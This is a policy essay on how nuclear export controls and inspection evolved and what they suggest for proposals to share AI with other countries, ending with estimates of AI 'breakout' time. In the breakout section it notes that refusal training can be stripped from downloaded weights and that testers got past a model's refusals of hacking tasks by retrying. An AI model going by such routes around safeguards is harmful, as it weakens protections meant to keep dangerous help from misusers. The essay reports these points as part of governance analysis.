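Two contracts showed that governments disagreed about how far to restrict nuclear exports. In June 1975, two months after the first London meeting, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. France signed its contract for Pakistan's reprocessing plant in 1976. Both suppliers insisted on IAEA inspection and on rules about copying the technology, and argued that these conditions were enough. The United States did not want them to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants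 at all.

France announced in December 1976 that it would approve no more exports of reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in June 1977. At first both said they would honour existing contracts, which were harder to give up than future sales. This was especially true for West Germany, because the sensitive technology had helped it win a reactor order from Brazil worth billions of dollars. France withdrew from its contract with Pakistan in 1978, while the German deal went ahead but gave Brazil little it could use.

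### The IAEA and Congress tighten their terms

The IAEA had been training people in reprocessing too. In 1977 it began requiring safeguards at plants that would benefit from its help with enrichment, reprocessing and similar technologies, and such aid largely ended. The agency kept helping countries look for uranium and make reactor fuel. Brown and Kaplow later found a link between weapons programmes and IAEA projects on the fuel cycle, a category that includes this permitted work.

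The United States went further than the London group. Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act with only three votes against it, and President Jimmy Carter signed it on 10 March 1978. A country without nuclear weapons now had to accept full-scope safeguards to buy American reactors or fuel. It also needed American permission to reprocess, and it would lose its supplies if it exploded a nuclear device. Countries with existing contracts had two years to comply.

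Congress also promised a reliable supply of fuel to countries that complied. It asked the president to propose an international stockpile of low-enriched uranium large enough to generate 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, or to run a hundred large power reactors for a year. Other governments did not take up the idea at the time. The IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2017, but it holds at most 90 tonnes, about enough to run one large reactor for three years.

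India's case showed that one supplier could achieve little alone. The United States had promised in 1963 to fuel the Tarapur power station for thirty years, and India regarded the new law as a breach of that contract. In 1980 the Senate allowed a last exception by 48 votes to 46. France took over the supply in 1982, and China and Russia later provided fuel too. India kept the power station running and never accepted full-scope safeguards. Argentina also lost its American enriched uranium. In 1978 it secretly began building an enrichment plant, which it announced in 1983. Its officials could cite the cut-off as their reason, as South Africa's could when their country began enriching fuel for its SAFARI-1 reactor.

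### The second wave, after Iraq

The Nuclear Suppliers Group held no full meetings between 1978 and 1991. Then the Gulf War exposed Iraq's hidden enrichment work. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted full-scope safeguards, yet it had bought machine tools, electronics and special materials from European companies and used them to build secret plants. Most of this equipment was not on the group's export control list because ordinary factories used it too.

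In 1992 the group agreed to control about 65 kinds of such "dual-use" equipment and materials. It also made full-scope safeguards a condition of supplying reactors and fuel, as American law had done since 1978. This second rule closed the gap that India and Brazil had used in the 1970s, but it would not have stopped Iraq, which had already accepted such safeguards. West Germany and France had dropped their opposition by then, partly because the Iraqi revelations had embarrassed their exporters.

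Suppliers adopted the requirement for full-scope safeguards when several of the countries it was aimed at were already moving to accept them. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil had agreed that year to inspect each other and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. By the end of the 1990s, India, Israel and Pakistan were the main countries still outside both the treaty and full-scope safeguards. The rule made it harder for them to buy reactors, but it exempted existing contracts. Russia cited a 1988 agreement to justify building two reactors in India, and China later made the same argument for reactors in Pakistan.

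Better export controls could not show the IAEA whether a country had an undeclared plant. Under the standard treaty agreement, inspectors mostly checked declared nuclear material at declared sites. In Iraq, they regularly visited Tuwaitha but did not see the enrichment work in other buildings on the same site. In 1993, North Korea refused to let inspectors examine two places where they suspected it was hiding reprocessing waste.

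The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997, expanded what governments must report and where inspectors may go. Inspectors can visit uranium mines, research laboratories and centrifuge workshops, even if those places hold no nuclear material (Arms Control Association, 2026). They can also ask to see undeclared sites to clear up an inconsistency, and take environmental samples to look for the tiny, hard-to-remove traces that enrichment and reprocessing leave.

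The protocol has produced results, such as South Korea's disclosure of its old plutonium and laser enrichment experiments soon after accepting it. Although 144 states have ratified the protocol, it is voluntary, so the governments that most need watching can refuse it or stop applying it. Syria never accepted it and secretly built a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. Iran suspended it in 2021.

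Finding a violation also does little good if nobody acts on it. In the 2014 collection *Moving Beyond Pretense*, Sokolski describes proposals from two former heads of IAEA safeguards. Olli Heinonen thought the agency could make more special inspections at short notice without unanimous approval from its board. Pierre Goldschmidt wanted safeguards to stay in force if a country left the treaty, and wanted the Security Council to agree on penalties in advance so that they would not depend on who the violator was. Sokolski doubted that governments would adopt Goldschmidt's ideas, and they have not.

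In 2004, after A. Q. Khan's centrifuge network came to light, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to every country that did not already have a working full-scale plant. Canada, which mines a lot of uranium and might have wanted to enrich it, objected to being permanently excluded. In 2011 the group agreed instead that a buyer should have full-scope safeguards and the Additional Protocol, or a regional inspection arrangement like the one between Argentina and Brazil. The United States led this effort for about a decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026).

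### India's exemption

In 2005, while suppliers were still arguing over those conditions, the Bush administration asked for an exception for India, the country whose explosion had led to the group's creation. India would divide its nuclear facilities into civilian and military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones. In return, it could buy reactors and fuel without full-scope safeguards. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter terms until 6 September 2008, when they gave way under heavy American pressure. India repeated its promise not to test, but the exemption did not require trade to stop automatically if it tested.

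Supporters of the US-India nuclear agreement argued that thirty years of refusing nuclear trade had not persuaded India to disarm. They said the agreement would at least place 14 of India's 22 power reactors under inspection, and that India, unlike A. Q. Khan, had not sold weapons technology. Critics objected that India would receive the benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without joining it, while other countries had given up the option of a bomb to get the same trade. They also argued that importing fuel for civilian reactors would let India use more of its own uranium for weapons.

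This last objection can be tested with arithmetic. A reactor making weapons-grade plutonium uses roughly one tonne of natural uranium for every 1,000 megawatt-days of heat. If they ran 70% of the time, CIRUS and the larger Dhruva reactor together would have needed about 36 tonnes a year. India was then mining a little under 300 tonnes a year, so its weapons reactors already had enough.

The larger danger came from the eight power reactors that India kept from inspection. One of the smaller ones produces about 750 megawatts of heat. Running it to make weapons-grade plutonium would use about 190 tonnes of uranium a year and produce about 170 kilograms of plutonium, more than twenty significant quantities. No one has shown that India has done this, but before 2008 it could hardly have done so without taking uranium from its other power stations, which were already short of fuel. The exemption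 therefore removed a limit on India's arsenal, even if India has not taken full advantage of it.

The Bush administration had argued that the deal would lead to American reactor sales, but most of the trade went to other suppliers. The Arms Control Association points out that no American company has sold India a reactor since. The exemption also made it harder to hold other suppliers to the rules. When China announced two more reactors for Pakistan in 2010, it cited an older agreement as justification, but the exemption still left the United States badly placed to object.

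### What the rules prevented

Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply. Between 1974 and 1976, France and West Germany agreed to provide reprocessing technology to South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2013 that for more than three decades, with very few exceptions, no member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country that did not already have it. The export rules were only part of the reason. Orders for nuclear power stations also fell after the 1970s, and reprocessing turned out to cost more than buying new uranium, so fewer countries had a civilian reason to want these plants.

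The Carnegie Endowment also observed that the only countries to start enrichment or reprocessing programmes in those years had done so secretly. Some turned to Khan's black market, where they got incomplete plans and used parts instead of a finished plant with instructions and support from a French or German company. This delayed Iran's programme and defeated Libya's. Others, such as Brazil and Argentina, relied on their own engineers. In both cases suppliers gained time but lost the inspectors and foreign staff that an open sale would have brought. That was probably a good trade-off in Libya but a worse one in Pakistan, where nobody was inspecting the centrifuges.

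Export rules depend on suppliers being willing to lose business. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that when suppliers compete freely, a buyer can play them off against each other to get better technology with weaker conditions. The great powers can restrain the market if they cooperate. She argues that they do this best when one of them is dominant, less well when there are two, and worst when several are intense rivals.

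The history fits Gheorghe's argument fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together in London despite the Cold War, and the strictest general rules date from the 1990s, when the United States had no equal. But Iraq gave governments a pressing reason to act then, whatever the balance of power, and Khan did much of his business in the same decade. Gheorghe's theory explains sales by governments better than sales by private networks. If she is right, suppliers will find the rules harder to maintain now that China and Russia are major exporters and rivals of the United States.

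Importing countries have long complained that the rules protect those who already have the technology. The suppliers appointed themselves to write the export conditions and gave their customers no part in it, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States has also been inconsistent. It gave Japan advance consent to reprocess used fuel but for decades refused South Korea. The MIT Center for International Studies sees an "essential tension" between American readiness to use force against enrichment in Iran and American acceptance of it elsewhere.

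Suppliers can answer that few countries lose money by going without enrichment plants, because buying enriched uranium is usually cheaper than making it. They can add that a country benefits when its neighbours have no route to a bomb. These replies are good for a country that only wants electricity but weaker for one that fears losing its fuel, since India, Argentina and South Africa all had their American supplies cut off. The 2011 conditions are fairer than Bush's proposal would have been, because any country can meet them by accepting more inspection.

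### The Saudi agreement

The United States is now preparing to depart from those conditions. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and his Saudi counterpart signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026, and President Donald Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) calls the agreement the basis for a partnership worth billions of dollars over several decades.

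Saudi Arabia has no power reactor, but it wants to build two large ones and eventually make its own fuel. The agreement provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment. If the study is favourable and both governments consent in writing, Saudi Arabia could host a plant that enriches uranium to 5%. The limit could rise to 20% after a second study, and enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The United States has never given enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

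Americans would build and run the plant as a "black box", without letting Saudi staff see the centrifuges, according to press reports cited by the Arms Control Association. This could keep the design secret for some time, but it would not stop the Saudi government from seizing the plant. The joint study and the Saudi regulator's questions could also reveal useful information. If the study recommends against an American plant, a confidential letter reportedly lets Saudi Arabia build its own enrichment plant or turn to another supplier after ten years.

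The agreement also does not require the Additional Protocol. It relies instead on a special safeguards agreement that applies only to sites where the two countries work together. The table compares what inspectors can do under each arrangement, following the Arms Control Association's reading of the texts.

| Power of the inspectors | Standard full-scope safeguards | Additional Protocol | What the US-Saudi agreement adds |
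|---|---|---|---|
| Visit places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops | No | Yes | Nothing outside the joint sites |
| Visit undeclared sites | Only by special inspection, which is rare | Yes | No guaranteed access |
| Inspect at short notice | Limited | Yes | 24 hours' notice at joint sites |
| Sample the environment over a wide area | No | Yes | No |

The lack of access to undeclared sites matters most, because the Additional Protocol was meant to help inspectors find hidden plants. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Saudi Arabia was also slow to accept ordinary safeguards. Until 2024, it kept an arrangement meant for countries with almost no nuclear material, although it already had a finished research reactor that had no fuel.

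The case for the agreement rests largely on competition. Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies have been invited to bid for the first two Saudi reactors, and Menton (2026) notes in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* that other suppliers have in the past asked for fewer assurances than the United States. The administration says the agreement secures a privileged place for American companies, which would also give Washington influence over the programme. Menton adds that only two of the 26 American agreements in force, those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, require the partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing.

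That comparison supports the administration's position on enrichment but not on inspection. Menton finds that only two American partners, Argentina and Brazil, have not committed to the Additional Protocol, and they inspect each other. Competition is also a weak reason to offer enrichment, because neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in selling the technology to its customers. Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. An American offer meant to beat these rivals could instead lead them to start selling enrichment technology.

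The agreement may never lead to an enrichment plant. Trump wrote that "There will be no enrichment of material!", and Wright said he saw no reason for it in the near future. After the text became public, Nephew (2026) judged the agreement more favourably in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*. But even if no plant is built, the promise can influence other negotiations. The United Arab Emirates may ask to revise its own agreement if a neighbour gets better terms. In a November 2026 brief urging senators to reject the agreement, the Arms Control Association warns that if the United States makes an exception for its friend, other suppliers may make exceptions for America's adversaries.

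Some specialists want the United States to export more nuclear technology while keeping stricter terms. A task force report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) treats reviving American nuclear exports and upholding the treaty's existing bargains as ways to prevent proliferation. Nephew and Bowen (2025), in *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age*, propose updating Eisenhower's original offer. Reviving exports would restore some of the leverage that worked in South Korea, but only if the United States is still prepared to lose a sale.

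Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey expected a vote in early December on their resolution to block the Saudi agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). The resolution was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, which they do until January, and Trump could veto it. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement will probably take effect in December, but the new Congress could make it difficult to carry out. For example, lawmakers could refuse export licences until Saudi Arabia accepts the Additional Protocol, much as they once attached nonproliferation conditions to nuclear exports to China.

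## Proposals to share AI on the Atoms for Peace model

Since 2024 several researchers and the head of the AI company OpenAI have proposed that countries with advanced AI share it with others in return for restraint. Some cite Eisenhower's offer, but most of their proposals are closer to the rules that nuclear suppliers adopted after 1974, because a country would have to accept regulation or inspection before it received anything.

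### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group of states led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members, and keep high-risk systems from states outside the group. The shared benefits would compensate members for accepting regulation, and export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting members.

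The group's leverage would come from the specialised chips that developers need to train and run advanced models. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of these chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, could build a machine essential for making them. A country that broke the rules would risk losing its supply of chips and software. O'Keefe compares control over chips with control over highly enriched uranium, but points out that chips have far more harmless uses.

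Recipients could choose among subsidised use of AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms, partly because some people in developing countries think programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short of their promises. He also warns that a country might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights (the model's trained parameters). Canada faced this problem with India once CIRUS was running. The benefits would have to be valuable to members without helping them defect, and O'Keefe leaves open how to achieve both.

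O'Keefe's plan would also restrict the suppliers by having the leading states police their own AI companies, whereas Atoms for Peace put no limit on the American arsenal. He worries that these states would be lenient if they came to see the companies as vital to national security, or if they developed advanced AI themselves.

### What suppliers could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches. Suppliers could share the means of building AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They could share the use of finished systems, through applications or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Or they could share money, such as part of AI companies' profits. Atoms for Peace resembled the first approach, because it mostly shared the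 means of building a nuclear industry. Sharing money would not transfer technology directly, though a recipient could spend it on chips.

Some supporters of benefit sharing want faster growth in poorer countries, some want those countries to be technologically independent, and governments with advanced AI may want allies or influence. The last two aims conflict, because a supplier that wants influence prefers to share things it can take back, which leaves the recipient dependent on it. Dennis and colleagues note that one side may see the power to coerce recipients as a danger and the other may see it as an advantage. Homi Bhabha understood this conflict too, and bought nuclear technology from several countries so that none could control India's programme.

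They also warn that benefit sharing could be redundant, since companies already sell AI in most countries. This would weaken any bargain, because a government has little reason to accept inspection in return for something its citizens can already buy. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals. That is sensible as aid, but it would probably do little to persuade governments to show restraint. The United States had leverage over South Korea and Taiwan because their governments badly needed power reactors and fuel.

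### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an International AI Agency that would promote the use of AI, set safety standards and check that countries followed them. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that did not meet those standards.

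Belfield would build this up in stages. Governments would first register each advanced chip, then record who held it and audit the holders at random. Later chips could have built-in security features. For example, an inspector could send a chip a coded signal and time the reply, which would take longer to arrive from a chip smuggled to a distant country. Chips could also need regular permission to keep working.

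Suppliers would have much more leverage if chips needed regular permission to keep working. Belfield argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips, because new ones soon make old ones uncompetitive. But a country that wanted a dangerous capability rather than a competitive industry might manage with the chips it already had. Chips that needed regular permission would be more like a nuclear power station, which eventually stops without new fuel. O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well such controls would withstand a determined and well-funded state.

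Critics of an "IAEA for AI" say that software is intangible and that the real IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that developing the most advanced AI depends heavily on physical resources. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run might need five gigawatts of electricity, enough for a city of a million people. Many steps in the chip supply chain also depend on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use nuclear item that suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers. He admits that his plan would be less attractive if better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a model.

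Belfield says most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful. This is fair for the nuclear material that governments declare, but the agency missed Iraq's secret enrichment work at a site it regularly visited. An AI agency could miss hidden data centres in the same way. It would also have to worry about thieves copying finished AI models, which they can't do with enriched uranium.

### What governments and companies have begun

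In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups for access to advanced chips and model weights. Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect and now prefers to export American chips and models through deals with individual countries. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology chief, rejected multilateral governance of AI at a summit in New Delhi, according to *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026). The administration's deals with individual countries resemble the 43 bilateral nuclear agreements that the United States had negotiated by early 1957.

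OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the same summit that the world needed a body like the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In July he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) calls enforcement the open question. The offer is close to Eisenhower's, and like his it would help American companies find customers.

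In September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* detailed the standards further, calling for common measurements and incident reports. Two days later Altman asked the United Nations Security Council for global standards and said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

Foreign users had meanwhile learned how quickly they could lose access to American AI. In June 2026 the American government temporarily barred foreigners from the two most powerful models made by Anthropic, another American AI company, citing national security. Anthropic restored access to one of them around the start of July. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reports that Altman assured G7 leaders in June that OpenAI recognised their sovereignty, but said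 the company would be governed by American law. Ahmad, writing in a Pakistani newspaper, concluded that foreign institutions only rent American AI and can lose it at any time.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended giving other countries useful AI applications so that fewer of them would want the computing power to develop advanced models themselves. Fear of losing access could undermine this American aim. India, Argentina and South Africa found other suppliers or enriched uranium themselves after losing American fuel, and countries that fear losing AI may similarly look for other suppliers or develop their own models.

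In July President Xi Jinping of China announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. That is about 1,000 places a year, more than the total of 784 foreigners who attended the American nuclear schools at Argonne and Oak Ridge between 1955 and 1965, though some of the Chinese seminars may be very short.

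### Limits triggered by tested capabilities

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author examined Atoms for Peace as a model for AI. They credit it with helping to create the IAEA and international norms, but say it also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases and deepened Cold War divisions. India's history supports their point about weapons, though the evidence is stronger that the gift of the CIRUS reactor reduced the time India needed to build a bomb than that India actually built one sooner.

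They see several obstacles to repeating the bargain. Suppliers of reactor fuel could limit enrichment to 20% and measure whether a shipment complied, but AI has no obvious equivalent threshold separating safe models from dangerous ones. Intense competition also makes it hard for countries and companies to promise convincingly that they will put safety first. Withholding chips could worsen the rivalry between the great powers and perhaps even start an AI arms race.

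Hatz and her co-author therefore suggest controlling dangerous capabilities instead of relying on hardware controls. Holden Karnofsky described one way to do this, the "if-then commitment", in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Developers agree in advance to apply particular safeguards if tests show that a model has a specified dangerous capability, and they carry on without those safeguards until then. A supplier could use the same method to decide how to share a model. It might publish the weights unless tests showed that the model could substantially help a novice make a chemical weapon. In that case, it could offer only hosted access, in which the model stays on the supplier's computers, and block dangerous requests.

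Agreeing on the trigger beforehand would prevent disputes like the one over India's undefined promise of "peaceful purposes". But the tests would have to find the capability before the supplier handed over the model. Hatz and her co-author say that verifying the safety of advanced AI is very hard. Their alternative only partly avoids this problem, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not prove that the model has none.

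O'Keefe would use capability tests too, and would let each country set its own rules for models without dangerous capabilities. He differs from Hatz and her co-author mainly over whether to deny chips to countries that stay outside the agreement.

### Whether nuclear policy is the wrong model

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the nuclear model for AI altogether. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Uranium and plutonium met that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that no ingredient of AI does. Smugglers have taken advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware.

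They also argue that AI is useful throughout the economy and gains value gradually as it improves, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. They would rather strengthen bodies that already set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Nuclear history resembles AI more than this suggests. Kemp found that nearly any state can now develop a basic centrifuge, and countries such as Iran have gained influence from being close to a bomb without building one. Nuclear export controls often delayed countries instead of shutting them out, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that chip controls can cause delay too. Their point about gradual improvement is stronger, because a supplier may never see one obvious moment to stop. Aviation standards, their alternative model, work partly because every government wants its aircraft to land safely. But similar standards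 for AI would do little about a government that wanted AI for a purpose others feared.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and defends the comparison. Hatz argues that even if the technologies are very different, the analogy can help people describe strategic problems, warn them about past mistakes and make it possible to discuss ambitious ideas. For example, according to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason.

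The review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether it leads to good policy. It included only works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so it largely leaves out people who found nothing useful there. Many of the works conclude that copying the IAEA would be a mistake, which is close to what Horowitz and Kahn say. Horowitz and Kahn's objection is strong against copying nuclear institutions, but weaker against using the nuclear record as a warning about what can go wrong when countries share a technology.

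### Firms, inspection and rival suppliers

In the 1950s the American government owned the uranium it offered, but private companies own most of the leading AI models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI is much harder to contain than nuclear weapons because tens of firms and countries are developing it. For sharing, though, private ownership matters less than whether a government can control what its companies export. The French company Saint-Gobain kept working on Israel's reprocessing plant after the French government withdrew. The American government, by contrast, cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models with a single order, though no government could do this once a company had published a model's weights.

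The difference in inspection matters more, and it does not always make AI harder to control. A supplier that hosts a model can record every request, whereas the IAEA visited Iraq's reactors only twice a year. Once a model is downloaded, nobody can monitor its use in this way. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends limiting the requests users can make, checking who they are, and restricting the computing power available for training. Even with hosted access, the same question about a virus could come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, and many governments would not want a foreign company to read their requests.

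Checking how countries develop AI would also require companies to reveal some of their secrets. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five sets of security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and concluded that verification was essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons programme that defectors later exposed. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the convention partly to protect companies' proprietary information.

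Competition between suppliers is the most serious problem for these proposals. In the first years of Atoms for Peace, most countries had few places besides the United States to get a reactor. A country that dislikes American conditions on AI can already turn to China, whose companies publish capable open-weight models. The United States can therefore demand restraint only in return for chips or models that China cannot match. O'Keefe expected his plan to be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and did not join.

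Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit large-scale training and dangerous research while letting people keep using current, safe AI. This would address the rivalry between the two countries directly, much as American and Soviet cooperation in London did for nuclear exports in 1975. But the United States and the Soviet Union only had to agree on what to sell to others, whereas the United States and China would also have to stop developing more powerful AI themselves.

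## Whether AI access would give recipients breakout potential

A country that receives AI under any of these proposals could later use it in ways the supplier had forbidden. Breakout time for AI would be the time a recipient needs to go from permitted use to having a model that no supplier controls and that can, for example, break into computer networks or help make a pathogen. AI has no equivalent of a significant quantity, so anyone estimating breakout time has to work from the recipient's computing power or from tests of its models. The estimate also depends on what the supplier shares.

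| Form of sharing | Dangerous use it permits now | What remains if the supplier withdraws | Closest nuclear export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Whatever users can get past the supplier's filters | Saved answers, code and designs | Isotopes from the supplier's own reactors |
| Chips | Training or running models without supervision | The chips, until they wear out | A natural-uranium reactor such as CIRUS |
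| Downloadable weights | Anything the model can do without its safeguards | Every copy of the model | HEU fuel, if recipients could copy it |
| Training of researchers | Little without chips or a model | What the trainees learned | The reactor school at Argonne |

### What a recipient keeps

Hosted access leaves the recipient with the least when sharing ends. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the supplier can withdraw the model. A hospital that buys medical isotopes is in a similar position to the recipient, because it has no reactor to make more when deliveries stop. The AI recipient still has any code or designs the model has already produced. It could also train its own model on saved answers, a method called distillation, though the supplier's filters should have kept many of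 the most dangerous answers out.

Chips are more like CIRUS, because a data centre that trains a medical model can also train one for hacking, and it keeps working after the supplier's engineers have left. In one respect chips are harder to control than a reactor. The power of CIRUS limited its plutonium output, however skilled its operators became, but the same stock of chips can train better models each year as training methods improve.

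Downloadable weights resemble highly enriched uranium fuel because they are ready for use on arrival. But the United States could ship fuel home, whereas nobody can recall weights that users have copied. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. AISI's testers did not need to undo it when DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused their hacking tasks, because retrying a few times got past the refusals.

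Running these models is also cheap. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Training researchers gives a country little that is dangerous by itself, but it makes chips and weights more useful. AI companies seem to value this knowledge highly. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers" (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A foreign researcher who had worked inside such a company could take some of that knowledge home, though a university course would pass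 on much less.

### A worked example

A recipient with chips would first need to know how much computation a leading model takes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. (Jared Kaplan is the company's chief science officer.) The training time is then:

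time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Nvidia's H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that developers achieve in practice, and 40% is a reasonable figure. With 100,000 of these chips, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

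Better methods shorten breakout time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year.

The United States is already licensing faster chips for export. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

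| Stock of chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for the same capability a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 10¹⁵ a second | 29 days | 5 days |
| 10,000 at 10¹⁵ a second | 289 days | 48 days |
| 35,000 GB300s | 33 days | 5.5 days |

Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a unit with two processors. If the licences count those units, the times in the last row are half as long. Either way, each licence covers enough computing power to train a model of this size in about a month or less. The licences came with security and reporting requirements, so the United States would have a chance to object if either company openly trained such a model.

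The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It rests partly on three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave Ho and colleagues a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. After a year, the 29 days could still be 29 days or have fallen to 14 hours. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large models. A recipient would benefit only if it learned the better methods, and Anthropic was trying to prevent that with its redactions.

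The 10²⁶ figure may also understate what the best models need. Kaplan's disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, another user pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more.

The calculation leaves out nearly everything except the chips. Like the IAEA's conversion times, the times in the table assume that everything else is ready. The recipient would also need good training data, up-to-date methods and skilled staff, and it would have to pay for experiments and failed attempts before the run that worked. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Running 100,000 chips for 29 days takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140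 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, or 1.4% of Anthropic's spending for the quarter. Much of the other 98.6% went to serving customers, but some paid for the research that makes such a run possible.

Even so, the low figure is a problem for agreements that depend on watching large data centres. backslashN notes that one such plan would let researchers publish better training methods, because inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to use them. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, far less than the five gigawatts Belfield expected the largest training run to need by 2030.

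Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about regulation. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended since June regulating models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the previous threshold. At that threshold, inspectors would have to find data centres of about 1,000 chips, which could train such a model in 289 days.

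### Starting from someone else's model

A recipient might not have to train a model from scratch, because it could download one and train it further. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training its own earlier model, Kimi K3, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

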